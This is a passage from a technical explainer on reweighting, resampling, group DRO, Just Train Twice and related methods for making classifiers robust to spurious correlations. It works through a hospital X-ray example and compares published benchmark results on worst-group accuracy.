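*Upsampling within each label* repeats images from the rarer hospital until both hospitals are equally common among the ill and equally common among the healthy. Each of the 40 ill patients at B then appears 16 times, which gives 640 ill patients from each hospital. The healthy patients need no change, because each hospital already has 160.

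*Reweighing* comes from research on discrimination. *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination* (Kamiran and Calders, 2011) uses an example of ten job applicants, in which an employer accepted four of the five men and two of the five women. If sex and acceptance were independent, accepted women would make up 0.5 × 0.6 = 30% of the applicants. They make up 20%, so each gets a weight of 0.3 / 0.2 = 1.5. Rejected women get 0.67, accepted men 0.75 and the one rejected man 2. The weighted acceptance rate is then 60% for both sexes. The formula is the same as the joint-balancing weight P(y)P(u) / P(y,u), with sex in place of hospital, and was published eight years before causal bootstrapping.

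The table gives the group sizes for each scheme and for the back-door weights:

| Scheme | Ill, A | Ill, B | Healthy, A | Healthy, B | Share ill | Share from A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | 640 | 40 | 160 | 160 | 68% | 80% |
| Class balancing | 471 | 29 | 250 | 250 | 50% | 72% |
| Equal groups, weighted | 250 | 250 | 250 | 250 | 50% | 50% |
| Equal groups, subsampled | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 50% | 50% |
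| Upsampling within each label | 640 | 640 | 160 | 160 | 80% | 50% |
| Reweighing | 544 | 136 | 256 | 64 | 68% | 80% |
| Back-door, original class sizes | 544 | 136 | 256 | 64 | 68% | 80% |
| Back-door, equal classes | 400 | 100 | 400 | 100 | 50% | 80% |

Every scheme except class balancing makes label and hospital independent. Their weights are all proportional to

q(y) q(u) / P(y, u)

where q(y) and q(u) are the label and hospital frequencies that the analyst wants. Reweighing keeps both original frequencies, and equal group sizes set both to one half. Upsampling within each label makes the hospitals equally common but also raises the share of ill patients. When the confounder is on record and has only a few values, the causal derivation therefore produces nothing that simple counting could not.

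The causal graph helps the analyst choose which variable to use as u and avoid balancing on hospital admission, which would create a new shortcut. It also provides the front-door weights for data that include a mediator but no hospital codes. Class balancing is the only simple scheme in the table that can be used on such data, and it leaves the shortcut in place.

### One weight, two causal stories

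Kamiran and Calders also describe a case with several hospitals, in which researchers survey patients in different regions with vague questions, such as whether the patient is anxious. One researcher answers "yes" more readily than the others, so a classifier trained on the surveys might learn that patients in that researcher's region are unusually anxious. The proposed remedy depends on the assumption that differences between the sources come from how people labelled the data, not from the patients themselves.

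In the X-ray example, by contrast, hospital A really does have more ill patients, and its diagnoses are correct. The weights are the same in both cases, but they solve less of the survey's problem because they equalise the recorded rate of anxiety across researchers without correcting any of the doubtful answers.

Another technique from Kamiran and Calders, massaging, does change labels. A preliminary classifier ranks the applicants, and the analyst switches the labels of the most promising rejected women and the least promising accepted men until the acceptance rates match. In the example with ten applicants, one switch of each kind is enough. Front-door resampling also changes labels, but it does so because a mediator accounts for the label's effect on the input, whereas massaging treats some recorded decisions as unjust.

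### Effects of the remaining frequencies

The choice of q(y) affects the probabilities that a classifier learns. As with the back-door weights, a patient with the lung shadow has a predicted 75% probability of illness with equal classes and 86% with the original class sizes. Upsampling within each label raises this to 92%, because it increases the share of ill patients from 68% to 80%. This side effect occurs because the split between hospitals was more uneven among the ill than among the healthy, so balancing it required more copies of ill patients. If the true frequency of illness is known, the analyst can correct the odds after training, here by multiplying them by 2.125 / 4.

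The choice of q(u) affects the ideal classifier when the marks the hospital leaves on the image mix with signs of disease, but not when they are separate. In the earlier example, where either pneumonia or an old scanner can make an image hazy, a hazy image meant a 67% probability of pneumonia when half of the images came from the old scanner. If 80% come from the old scanner, the probability falls to 56%, because more healthy patients have hazy images.

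Both figures are right, but for different populations. Reweighing and the back-door weights keep the current mix of scanners, as P(x | do(y)) requires. Equal group sizes suit a population divided evenly among the four groups. They also appeal to anyone who cares about worst-group accuracy, because they make the average loss over the data equal to the plain average of the four groups' losses.

The targets also give different weight to the 40 ill patients at B. Each of these patients' images counts 3.4 times on average after reweighing, 6.25 times with equal groups of 250, and 16 times after upsampling within each label.

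### Group DRO

Equal weights don't guarantee equal performance, because some groups are harder to learn than others. *Group distributionally robust optimization* (group DRO) adjusts the weights during training to help whichever group is doing worst. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, define its goal as the network parameters θ that solve

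min over θ of max over g of E[loss | group g]

Their algorithm keeps a weight for each group. At each step it takes an example from one group, multiplies that group's weight by exp(η × loss), where η is a small step size, and rescales all the weights so that they add up to 1. It then updates the network in proportion to the group's weight.

Suppose a network has started to rely on the hospital to predict the diagnosis. Its loss is 0.1 for ill patients at A and healthy patients at B, 1.5 for healthy patients at A, and 2 for ill patients at B. The groups start with equal weights, and η is 0.1. After ten turns for each group with unchanged losses, the ill patients at B would have 52% of the weight and the healthy patients at A 32%. Under these weights, 20% of the patients at A are ill, compared with 87% at B. The link between hospital and diagnosis has reversed, so relying on the hospital as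 before now increases the loss. If the network overcorrects, the losses of the other two groups rise and they regain weight.

Group DRO therefore has no fixed target distribution. It minimizes the network's loss on its worst group, and the resulting weights need not make label and hospital independent. Sagawa and colleagues prove that if the loss is convex (roughly, if it has a single valley), some fixed weighting has the same solution, but finding that weighting is as hard as solving the original problem. Neural networks do not have convex losses, and for non-convex losses the paper gives an example with two data points and one parameter in which no fixed weights lead to the best worst-case solution.

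Small groups also tend to have a larger gap between training and test performance. The paper compensates by adding C / √n to each group's loss, where n is the group's size and C is a setting to tune. This raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% on Waterbirds, a dataset of bird photographs pasted onto land or water backgrounds. The classifier has to distinguish waterbirds from landbirds, and only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land.

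### Just Train Twice

Group DRO requires a group label for every training example. *Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) instead uses the errors of a first network to choose which examples to upweight. The method trains this network briefly in the ordinary way, collects the training examples that it misclassifies, and then trains a second network on data in which each of those examples appears several times. If the first network trains for too long, it will memorise the training data and make no errors.

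If the first model identified only the hospital, its errors would be the 40 ill patients at B and the 160 healthy patients at A. With four copies of each misclassified patient, the data would contain 640 ill and 640 healthy patients from A, and 160 of each from B. Back-door weights with equal classes would give the same proportions, since the weight for misclassified patients is 5, four times the 1.25 for the rest. With 20 copies, 17% of the patients at A would be ill and 83% of those at B, so the shortcut would be reversed, with B now predicting illness.

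The right number of copies depends on the strength of the link, which the analyst can't calculate without hospital codes. Liu and colleagues choose it by trying several values and measuring worst-group accuracy on a smaller validation set that does have group labels. Those labels are essential, because when the team chose settings by average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 62.5% on Waterbirds and from 81.1% to 40.6% on CelebA, the celebrity photographs in which few men are blond. On Waterbirds, though, a small set of 119 labelled images worked as well as the full validation set.

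A real first model makes a more mixed set of errors. On Waterbirds, it misclassified 87.5% of the waterbirds on land, but they made up only 19% of all its errors. The rest included waterbirds on water, which follow the shortcut but belong to the rarer class. Leaving waterbirds on water out of the repeated examples lowered worst-group accuracy from 86.7% to 80.7%. Replacing every repeated image with a random one from the same group lowered accuracy on the worst group by only 0.7 points. The benefit evidently comes from the mix of groups rather than the particular images, which makes Just Train Twice a form of subgroup reweighting with estimated groups.

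Across Waterbirds, CelebA and two text datasets, the method closed on average 75% of the gap in worst-group accuracy between ordinary training and group DRO. But on one of the text datasets, balancing the classes alone did about as well as group DRO.

### Simple balancing against more elaborate methods

The early comparisons gave the methods different amounts of tuning. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2022), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, tried 50 random combinations of settings for every method on every dataset, ran each combination five times and chose between them by worst-group accuracy on the validation set. Besides Waterbirds and CelebA, they used two text datasets. In MultiNLI, the classifier decides whether one sentence contradicts another, follows from it or does neither, and words such as "never" often accompany contradictions. In CivilComments,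 it looks for toxic comments, which mention groups such as women or Muslims more often than other comments do. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent:

| Method | Group labels in training | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | No | 85.5 | 79.7 | 67.6 | 61.3 | 73.5 |
| Just Train Twice | No | 85.6 | 75.6 | 67.5 | 67.8 | 74.1 |
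| Equal classes, resampled | No | 86.1 | 82.9 | 68.0 | 67.5 | 76.2 |
| Equal classes, subsampled | No | 82.4 | 79.9 | 64.9 | 51.2 | 69.6 |
| Equal groups, resampled | Yes | 87.6 | 84.3 | 69.6 | 72.0 | 78.4 |
| Equal groups, subsampled | Yes | 89.1 | 85.6 | 68.9 | 71.8 | 78.8 |
| Group DRO | Yes | 87.1 | 86.9 | 78.0 | 69.9 | 80.5 |

Group DRO has the best average, but its lead comes entirely from MultiNLI. On the other three datasets, it averages 81.3%, the same as resampling to equalize the groups and slightly below subsampling's 82.2%. Subsampling was also faster, taking 5 minutes per pass through the data, compared with 39 for group DRO.

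Idrissi and colleagues suggest that balancing is too drastic for MultiNLI because the shortcut is weak. By their counts, only 7% of the training pairs contain one of the negation words, so a network has to learn something else to do well on the remaining 93%. Subsampling to equal group sizes would keep 9,126 of the 206,175 pairs, or 4%. Group DRO can shift weight towards the difficult groups without discarding so much data.

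Class balancing does not remove the link between label and shortcut, but it can still help when the worst group belongs to the rarer class. Blond people are 15% of CelebA, so giving the two classes equal weight raises the share of blond men from 0.9% to 2.9%. In the X-ray example, the worst group belongs to the more common class, and class balancing would reduce its weight from 40 patients to 29. Subsampling the classes is even riskier. It would leave about 19 of the ill patients from B, and Idrissi and colleagues advise against it.

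Ordinary training reached 79.7% worst-group accuracy on CelebA here, but only 47.2% in the comparison by Liu and colleagues and 47.8% in the one by Sagawa and colleagues. The wider search for settings is the most likely reason. This gap of about 32 points is far larger than any between the methods in the table, and it leaves Just Train Twice with almost no apparent benefit. Group labels also mattered more in the validation set than in the training set. When Idrissi and colleagues chose settings by average accuracy, every method's worst-group accuracy fell by between 10 and 24 points.

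Tan and colleagues describe resampling and reweighting as competitive, fast to train and free of extra settings. *Deep Attention Reweighting* (2026) still includes both among its baselines, along with group DRO, on six image datasets.

### Does group DRO beat fixed weights?

A table in Qiao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Group-Robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions*, suggests that it does. Group DRO scores higher than equal groups by resampling on three of four datasets and averages 82.0% against 78.4%. But the figures for resampling are identical to those of Idrissi and colleagues, while the group DRO figures for three of the datasets match those of Sagawa and colleagues. The comparison therefore combines results from experiments with different tuning. In the following table, the first number in each pair is for equal groups by resampling and the second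 for group DRO:

| Source | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sagawa and colleagues | 88.0 / 91.4 | 83.3 / 88.9 | 64.8 / 77.7 | not tested |
| Idrissi and colleagues | 87.6 / 87.1 | 84.3 / 86.9 | 69.6 / 78.0 | 72.0 / 69.9 |
| Qiao and colleagues | 87.6 / 91.4 | 84.3 / 88.9 | 69.6 / 77.7 | 72.0 / 70.0 |

Only the first two rows compare the methods directly. In both, group DRO does much better on MultiNLI and also comes out ahead on CelebA, though the CelebA gap in the second row is within the variation between runs. The Waterbirds results conflict. An analyst whose data has a strong shortcut and known groups risks little by trying fixed weights first.

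Qiao and colleagues provide better evidence about fixed weights with a method that learns a separate weight for each example. It trains a network without weights on 90% of the training data, then retrains only the last layer on the remaining 10%. To choose the weights, it estimates how a small change in each one would affect the loss of the worst groups in a separate set with group labels. Its worst-group accuracy averaged 82.5%, compared with 81.5% for an established method that retrains the last layer on equal groups. As expected, the learned weights raised the minority groups' share, but they did not give every group the same total weight. Equal group sizes are evidently a sensible starting point for worst-group accuracy but not the optimum.

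*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) found that group DRO generally corrected shortcuts more strongly than the established method, deep feature reweighting (DFR), and gave steady improvements across datasets, but required more computation.

### A benchmark from 2026

*Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (Jo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compares group DRO with later methods. Group DRO still performs well, with a worst-group accuracy of 90.6% on Waterbirds and 89.3% on CelebA, against 90.9% and 90.4% for POTER, the paper's new method. POTER needs group labels for a validation set but not for the training data. The comparison does not include a network trained with fixed group weights.

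Like causal reweighting, POTER computes all its weights before training and trains once. The analyst builds a reference set from validation images that contradict the shortcut, such as waterbirds on land and landbirds on water. POTER then uses optimal transport to measure how well each training image fits the reference images with the same label, and gives more weight to images that fit well. Optimal transport finds the way to turn one collection of points into another with the least total movement. The weights depend on the content of the images, unlike back-door weights, and they vary considerably within a group.

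POTER leaves label and background clearly correlated. In the original Waterbirds data, 95% of waterbirds and 5% of landbirds have a water background. The paper's average weights for the four groups imply that these shares become 78% and 52% after weighting. Worst-group accuracy is still as high as with group DRO, so a network may not need perfectly balanced data to stop relying on a shortcut, at least when informative images get more weight.

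The methods differ much more when some labels are wrong. With 30% of the training labels flipped at random, group DRO's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 90.6% to 52.2%, while POTER's fell from 90.9% to 85.3%. Jo and colleagues attribute such drops to methods that treat high-loss examples as informative, because mislabelled examples also have high losses.

Wrong labels also put examples in the wrong groups if the analyst defines groups by the recorded label. About 39 of the 56 waterbirds on land would keep their correct label, but they would share their group with about 1,049 mislabelled landbirds. Any scheme that gives this group extra weight would then mostly be giving it to mislabelled examples. Fixed weights, including causal ones, do not prevent this either.

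### Choosing the groups

In all the benchmarks, the analyst knows which attribute is the shortcut. In practice, the analyst may only see that a classifier works less well for some patients and balance the data for them. Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when the chosen groups do not match the cause of the problem, in *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation*.

They constructed the same situation in four datasets. In the chest X-rays, the label was fluid around the lungs, the shortcut was a pacemaker, and the other attribute was the patient's sex. Pacemaker status matched the diagnosis for 95% of one sex and 80% of the other, while sex itself was not associated with the diagnosis. After ordinary training, accuracy on similar data differed by 12 points between the sexes, so balancing by sex would have seemed a natural response.

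Alloula and colleagues trained networks with resampling and with group DRO, using 15 ways of dividing the data into groups, and tested them on data without the shortcut. The best groupings raised the AUC by more than 0.07 over ordinary training, and the worst lowered it by up to 0.08. The next table gives averages over the four datasets and both methods. Accuracy is for the value of the other attribute (sex, in the X-rays) on which the networks did worse, and the gap is the difference in accuracy between the two values. The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the best achievable weighted training distribution and the test distribution, and is zero if the two are the same.

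| Groups based on | Distance | Lower accuracy (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 0.527 | 70.5 | 6.4 |
| Other attribute | 0.527 | 69.4 | 7.2 |
| Other attribute and label | 0.527 | 69.9 | 7.4 |
| Shortcut and label | 0.113 | 77.9 | 3.2 |
| All three | 0 | 79.2 | 2.0 |

Balancing by sex did not help the sex for which the model performed worse, but balancing by pacemaker did. The four combinations of sex and diagnosis were already equally common, so resampling them leaves the distribution unchanged and the pacemaker as useful for predicting the diagnosis as before. Alloula and colleagues conclude that a difference in performance between groups is not enough reason to balance those groups. An analyst who knows that the pacemaker causes the difference can choose the right groups, and a causal graph records that kind of knowledge.

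The distance predicted AUC well, with correlations between 0.73 and 0.97. It can't explain why some groupings did worse than ordinary training, since their distance is the same as ordinary training's. Alloula and colleagues found that even dividing the data into random groups generally did harm, and they suspect that the methods are less effective than ordinary training when there is no bias to correct. They advise against using the methods if nobody knows whether the recorded attributes are related to the bias.

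Errors in the group labels did less damage than a wrong choice of groups. The benefit of balancing by shortcut and label began to shrink when more than 10% of the group labels were wrong, but both methods still beat ordinary training when half were wrong.

Balancing by pacemaker, diagnosis and sex worked best, although sex was not a shortcut. Most of the patients whose pacemaker did not match their diagnosis were of one sex. Balancing only pacemaker and diagnosis gave these patients extra weight, but the pacemaker still matched the diagnosis for 73% of one sex and only 36% of the other. These imbalances cancel out across the whole dataset, but a network that can recognise a patient's sex from the X-ray could exploit both.

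## What weights do while a neural network trains

Weighting the loss, repeating images and discarding images push a network's parameters in the same direction on average if they aim for the same group proportions. But a real training run is finite, and joint balancing of the 1,000 X-rays means training on different images in each case:

- Weighting the loss uses all 1,000 images, with weights between 0.4 and 3.4.
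- A single resample with repeats contains about 586 different images, because chance leaves out the rest.
- Discarding images until the proportions are right leaves 294, because there are only 40 ill patients from hospital B and the other groups have to shrink to match.

### Effective sample size

The *effective sample size* is a rough measure of how much information remains after weighting. It is the number of equally weighted examples whose average would have about the same random error as the weighted average:

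(sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights)

Of the 680 ill patients, 640 have a back-door weight of 1.25 and 40 have a weight of 5. The weights add up to 1,000 and their squares to 2,000, so the effective sample size is 1,000² / 2,000 = 500. For the 320 healthy patients it is about 235.

That loss is moderate, but it grows quickly with the strength of the link. Suppose a class has 500 patients, most of them from one hospital, and the weights make the two hospitals equally common:

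| Share from the main hospital | Patients from the other | Weight of each, relative to the rest | Effective sample size | Patients left after discarding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 100 | 4 | 320 | 200 |
| 90% | 50 | 9 | 180 | 100 |
| 95% | 25 | 19 | 95 | 50 |
| 99% | 5 | 99 | 20 | 10 |

When the link is strong, the effective sample size is roughly four times the number of patients who don't fit it, regardless of how many do. Front-door weights reduce the effective sample size at least as much. In the worked example with a biomarker that agrees with the diagnosis 95% of the time, 1,000 patients gave an effective sample size of about 105 for simulating one class.

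By this measure, weighting keeps up to twice as much information as discarding. Large networks sometimes do better after discarding, however, because the formula describes averages, and a network that can memorise its training data does not behave like one.

### The vanishing effect of weights

Byrd and Lipton (2019), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained convolutional networks to tell cats from dogs, using 5,000 images of each. They weighted the loss for one class by up to 256 times as much as the other, in 17 different ratios. Early in training the weights strongly affected how many test images the networks labelled "dog". After 1,000 passes through the data the effect had gone. On average, 82% of the differently weighted models agreed about a test image, while 78% of the networks with the same weights but different random starting points did. (The first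 figure compares majority votes of nine networks, which makes agreement somewhat easier.)

The same thing happened with a language model that judged whether two sentences had the same meaning, and with cat and dog images after Byrd and Lipton flipped 5% of the labels. The networks could still fit every training example, including the mislabeled ones.

The reason lies in the shape of the usual loss. Call the score that a network gives the correct label, minus the score it gives the wrong one, the margin m. The cross-entropy loss for two classes is log(1 + e⁻ᵐ), which is close to e⁻ᵐ once m is large. Multiplying it by a weight w gives

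w e⁻ᵐ = e^−(m − ln w)

A weight of 3.4 therefore has the same effect as lowering the margin by ln 3.4, or about 1.2. Even a weight of 256 lowers it by only 5.5. Once the network classifies every training example correctly, it can keep reducing the loss by making all its scores larger. The margins then grow without limit, so a fixed reduction of 1.2 matters less and less. For a linear classifier, the boundary approaches the *maximum-margin* boundary, which leaves the widest possible gap between the classes. Its position depends on where the nearest examples lie, not on their weights.

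Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, proved that when a straight boundary can separate the classes, weights change how fast a linear classifier trained by gradient descent converges, but not which classifier it converges to. Convergence is fastest when the weights emphasise the examples closest to the boundary. The distance to the final classifier shrinks in proportion to 1 / log t, where t is the number of steps, so halving the distance that remains after 1,000 steps means training for a million steps in total. When no straight boundary separates the classes, the classifier has to make some errors, and the weights permanently affect which ones.

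Language models like the one Byrd and Lipton used normally train for three or four passes, but with the more extreme weights, the predictions took over 100 passes to settle. So if an analyst trains for an ordinary length of time, the weights will usually work to some extent, though how well depends on when training stops.

### Repeated and discarded images

Resampling with repeats has the same problem. Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2022), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, point out that a whole-number weight is equivalent to repeating an example that many times, and copies of a point do not move the maximum-margin boundary. Training on a causal bootstrap sample therefore has the same limit as training on one copy of each distinct image in it. In the X-ray example, the roughly 586 distinct images are still confounded, because 74% of those from hospital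 A show ill patients, compared with 42% from hospital B.

Discarding images removes points from the data, so it can move the boundary permanently. Byrd and Lipton found that networks trained on fewer images of one class assigned fewer test images to that class, and that weighting the loss to compensate did not restore the balance.

A similar argument applies to shortcuts. A large network can fit all 1,000 X-rays by recognising the hospital, which gives the right answer for 800 of them, and memorising the other 200. Extra weight on those 200 makes the network memorise them sooner, but doesn't make it less likely to rely on the hospital. If the analyst instead keeps 40 images from each of the four groups, recognising the hospital gives the right answer for only 80 of 160, no better than guessing. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues developed this explanation in *An investigation of why overparameterization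 exacerbates spurious correlations* (2020) and found that discarding examples from the large groups helped the small ones in large networks, where upweighting had failed.

Front-door resampling is a partial exception because it changes labels. In the biomarker example, a typical resample would include about 30 images labelled both "ill" and "healthy". No network can fit both labels for the same image, so the labels' frequencies still matter for those images, although a network can memorise the rest.

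### Changing the loss

Wang and colleagues blame the loss function and not the size of the network. They replace the exponential tail of cross-entropy with one that falls more slowly, such as 1/m for margins above 1. With a weight, this becomes

w / m = 1 / (m / w)

so a weight of 3.4 now divides the margin by 3.4. The margins can grow as large as they like and the factor stays the same. For linear classifiers, Wang and colleagues prove that the limiting boundary depends on the weights. They also describe a setting with very unequal classes in which the maximum-margin classifier gets at least one in eight balanced test examples wrong, while the error of their weighted classifier approaches zero.

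Wang and colleagues' most relevant experiment used 2% of the CelebA photographs, split by hair colour and gender into four groups of 1,446, 1,308, 468 and 33 images. They trained networks until they fitted every image, then tested them on groups of equal size. Weights made little difference with cross-entropy, which extends Byrd and Lipton's result from class weights to weights meant to counter a shortcut. Weights clearly helped with the new loss, and this combination beat weighted cross-entropy by up to 9 percentage points across this dataset and another of cats and dogs.

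The best results came from raising the usual weights to a power above one. In the linear theory, a class that is ten times rarer needs a weight of about 1,000, the cube of the usual 10. Wang and colleagues squared the weights in the CelebA experiment. This is awkward for causal reweighting, because squared back-door weights no longer simulate P(x | do(y)), and the causal graph doesn't determine which exponent to use. Discarding images and keeping the cross-entropy loss was also strongly competitive on both datasets.

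### Resampling or weighting the loss

Weights can make training unstable long before their effect fades. *Why resampling outperforms reweighting for correcting sampling bias with stochastic gradients* (An, Ying and Zhu, 2020) illustrates this with a model with one parameter, θ. One group of examples pulls θ towards −1, but only when θ is negative, and the other pulls it towards 1, but only when θ is positive. The second group makes up 60% of the population and 10% of the sample, so its weight is 0.6 / 0.1 = 6. The better solution is θ = 1.

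Suppose θ starts at 1.1 and the learning rate, which sets the size of each step, is 0.5. With resampling, the second group comes up in 60% of the steps, and each of those steps moves θ halfway back to 1. With weighting, the group comes up in only 10% of the steps, but each of those steps is six times as large, or three times the distance to 1. θ therefore overshoots, and the error doubles and changes sign each time. The values after successive steps on this group are 0.8, 1.4, 0.2, 2.6 and −2.2. The last value is on the wrong side, where the first group pulls θ towards −1.

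In this example, weighting is stable only at learning rates up to 0.33, because the learning rate times the weight must be at most 2. Resampling is stable at learning rates up to 2. An and colleagues show that weighting can also favour the worse solution at small learning rates, because its steps vary more in size. They also report that resampling did better in regression, classification and reinforcement learning experiments. Their analysis takes one example at a time, but in practice training averages over a batch, which makes the jumps smaller.

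Do, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting the Dataset Bias Problem from a Statistical Perspective*, reached the opposite conclusion using weights of 1 / P(y | u), the same as back-door weights. Their datasets were handwritten digits with coloured backgrounds (Colored MNIST), pictures of objects with different kinds of image corruption (Corrupted CIFAR10), and a version of CelebA. In each, only a small share of the training images broke the link between label and shortcut. The table gives test accuracy in percent:

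| Dataset | Images that break the link | Ordinary training | Weighted sampling | Weighted loss | BiasBal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 0.5% | 80.2 | 96.2 | 96.2 | 97.4 |
| | 5% | 97.0 | 98.9 | 98.6 | 98.9 |
| Corrupted CIFAR10 | 0.5% | 28.0 | 31.0 | 36.5 | 45.5 |
| | 5% | 59.3 | 69.9 | 70.3 | 72.6 |
| CelebA | 0.5% | 77.4 | 78.5 | 86.5 | 87.7 |
| | 5% | 86.4 | 86.9 | 87.8 | 88.8 |

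Do and colleagues write that weighting the loss was consistently better than weighted sampling, but on Colored MNIST sampling did as well or slightly better. The differences are large on the harder datasets when very few images break the link between the label and the biasing attribute. In the version of CelebA where 0.5% of images break it, there are 200 such images among 39,998. Weighted sampling draws each of them about 100 times per pass, or 16,000 times over 160 passes. On Corrupted CIFAR10, the network trained with weighted sampling did well early and then got worse, while the one trained with the weighted loss improved slowly but steadily. Do and colleagues suspect that sampling gives the network too little variety.

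Differences in how the weights were scaled may explain why the two papers reach different conclusions. Do and colleagues rescaled their weights so that the largest was 10, which avoids the huge steps in An and colleagues' example. Rescaling also gives most images a weight well below 1, so the network learns from them slowly and may have had less time to overfit. An analyst who weights the loss should therefore limit the largest weight or lower the learning rate, and one who repeats images should watch for a decline in performance late in training.

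BiasBal, an earlier method that Do and colleagues included for comparison, was best or tied for best in every row. It uses P(y | u) to adjust the network's predictions during training instead of using it as a weight. Suppose a network gives a patient with the lung shadow a 75% chance of illness, or odds of 3 to 1, at either hospital. BiasBal multiplies the odds by 4 for a patient at A and divides them by 4 for one at B. This gives 92% and 43%, the correct probabilities for the confounded data, so the network gains nothing by recognising the hospital. The analyst drops the adjustment after training. The method gives every image a normal weight, but it requires a change to the training program. The adjustment adds a constant to the network's scores, and Wang and colleagues note that such corrections also lose their effect once a network fits all its training data, unless the analyst stops early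 or uses regularization.

### Collapse late in training

LaBonte, Hill and colleagues reported a more abrupt failure in *The Group Robustness is in the Details* (2024), when they balanced the classes but not the groups. On CelebA and CivilComments, the collection of online comments, both upsampling and loss weighting improved worst-group accuracy at first. In long training runs, that accuracy then fell sharply until it was no better than after ordinary training.

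LaBonte and colleagues attribute the collapse to overfitting. Blond men are a small group within the smaller class, so class balancing heavily repeats or upweights each of their images, and the network memorises them individually. Back-door weights target such groups even more directly, so they probably carry the same risk, although the study did not test causal weights.

Discarding images avoids this collapse, but it can shrink a small group in the larger class, as it would with the ill patients at B. In Waterbirds, it cuts the landbirds on water from roughly 190 images to under 60 and lowers worst-group accuracy. LaBonte and colleagues propose a compromise, *mixture balancing*, which discards some of the larger class and then upsamples the smaller one to make up the difference, so no image has to appear as often.

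They also found that larger networks improved worst-group accuracy only with a suitable kind of balancing. With the wrong kind, large networks collapsed on CivilComments. On MultiNLI, the sentence-pair dataset, none of the networks they tried fitted all the training data, so the theory of vanishing weights may not describe large language datasets well.

### Stopping early and limiting the scores

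The simplest remedy is to stop training while the weights still have an effect. Wang and colleagues found in their experiments that early stopping improved weighted training with both losses. They chose the stopping point by weighted accuracy on a validation set. For the X-rays, that set would need to contain enough of the rare patients, but setting aside 20% of the 1,000 images would provide only eight ill patients from hospital B.

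L2 regularization, which penalises large network parameters, also preserves some of the weights' effect. It keeps the scores from growing without limit, so a handicap of 1.2 remains noticeable. Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, does not restrain the scores, and Byrd and Lipton found it did not preserve the effect. Batch normalization, which rescales the signals inside a network, did preserve some of it, for reasons they could not fully explain. Do and colleagues' CelebA networks used both L2 regularization and batch normalization, which may be why their weights still worked after 160 passes.

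Byrd and Lipton object that regularization is an odd way to control the effect of example weights. The analyst derives a weight of 5 from the data, but its effect then depends on the strength of an unrelated penalty, and nobody has a principled rule for setting that strength.

### Smaller weights

Analysts can also make extreme weights smaller. Kimura and Hino (2024), in *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning*, describe two common ways. One raises every weight to a power between 0 and 1, and the other uses a formula that prevents any weight from exceeding a chosen limit. Both accept some bias in return for stability. For the X-rays, taking the square roots of the back-door weights has these effects:

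| Weights | Hospital A's share of the ill | Hospital A's share of the healthy | AUC of a pure hospital detector | Effective sample size (ill / healthy) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94% | 50% | 0.72 | 680 / 320 |
| Square roots | 89% | 67% | 0.61 | 648 / 288 |
| Full | 80% | 80% | 0.50 | 500 / 235 |

Clipping the weights at 2.5 would give the same result here, since it also halves the ratio between the large weights and the small ones. Both methods leave half of the shortcut's advantage in place. Neither is worthwhile when the full weights still give an effective sample size of 735 patients, but either may be when the full weights reduce 500 patients to an effective sample size of 20.

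The right maximum weight depends on the strength of the link. Do and colleagues varied the maximum from 50 to a million on Colored MNIST, with 0.5% of the images breaking the link. Accuracy on test images that broke the link was highest at a maximum of 200, close to the ratio of 199 (99.5% to 0.5%) that full balancing requires. They estimated the weights from a deliberately biased network, without using the recorded colours.

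Large weights still cause trouble in recent work beyond Enouen and Galhotra's concept bottleneck models. In *Overcoming Spurious Correlations in Conditional Diffusion Models via Doubly Robust Target Correction*, Sakurai and Yamanishi (2026) apply joint-balancing weights to diffusion models, which generate data by gradually removing noise. They fine-tune an existing model and can guarantee an improvement only if the step size times the largest weight is below 2. This is essentially the limit from An and colleagues' example, because in both cases a larger correction overshoots. With a step size of 1, they had to clip the weights at 1.9.

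The test measured the distance between generated and true points for combinations of label and attribute that were extremely rare in the training data. On a spiral in ten dimensions, the median distance fell from 4.79 for the original model to 3.77 for a model trained from scratch with weights and 3.66 for the fine-tuned one. On a simpler dataset of clusters, it fell from 0.73 to 0.70 and 0.72 respectively, differences well within the spread between runs. The original model already did well on the clusters, which left little room for the weights to improve it.

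### Retraining the last layer

A network's last layer is a simple classifier that combines the features computed by the earlier layers. *Last-layer retraining* trains the whole network as usual, freezes every layer but the last, and refits that one on balanced data. Ordinary training may have learned features for the lungs as well as the hospital but combined them badly, in which case the new last layer can give the hospital features less influence.

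Retraining only the last layer avoids some of the difficulties with weights. That layer has far fewer parameters than the whole network, so it is less able to memorise the training data, and a moderate penalty is enough to limit memorisation. Repeating the retraining with different weights also takes little compute. The data can be balanced by discarding images, as in deep feature reweighting, or by using back-door weights.

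Retraining works best on images that the network did not train on, because the features of memorised images can make the classes look easier to separate than they are. Setting aside 10% of the 1,000 X-rays for this, the share that Qiao and colleagues used, would provide about four ill patients from hospital B, far too few to fit anything reliable. Retraining also can't help if the network never learned useful lung features, or if its features mix lungs and hospital so thoroughly that no combination of features separates the two.

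### Weights with an independence penalty

Makar and colleagues combine joint-balancing weights with a penalty on the network's features. Training minimizes

Σᵢ wᵢ × lossᵢ + α × MMD²

where MMD is the maximum mean discrepancy between the two confounder values, as in Schrouff and colleagues' penalty, but computed on the network's features and with the same weights as the loss. The setting α determines the strength of the penalty.

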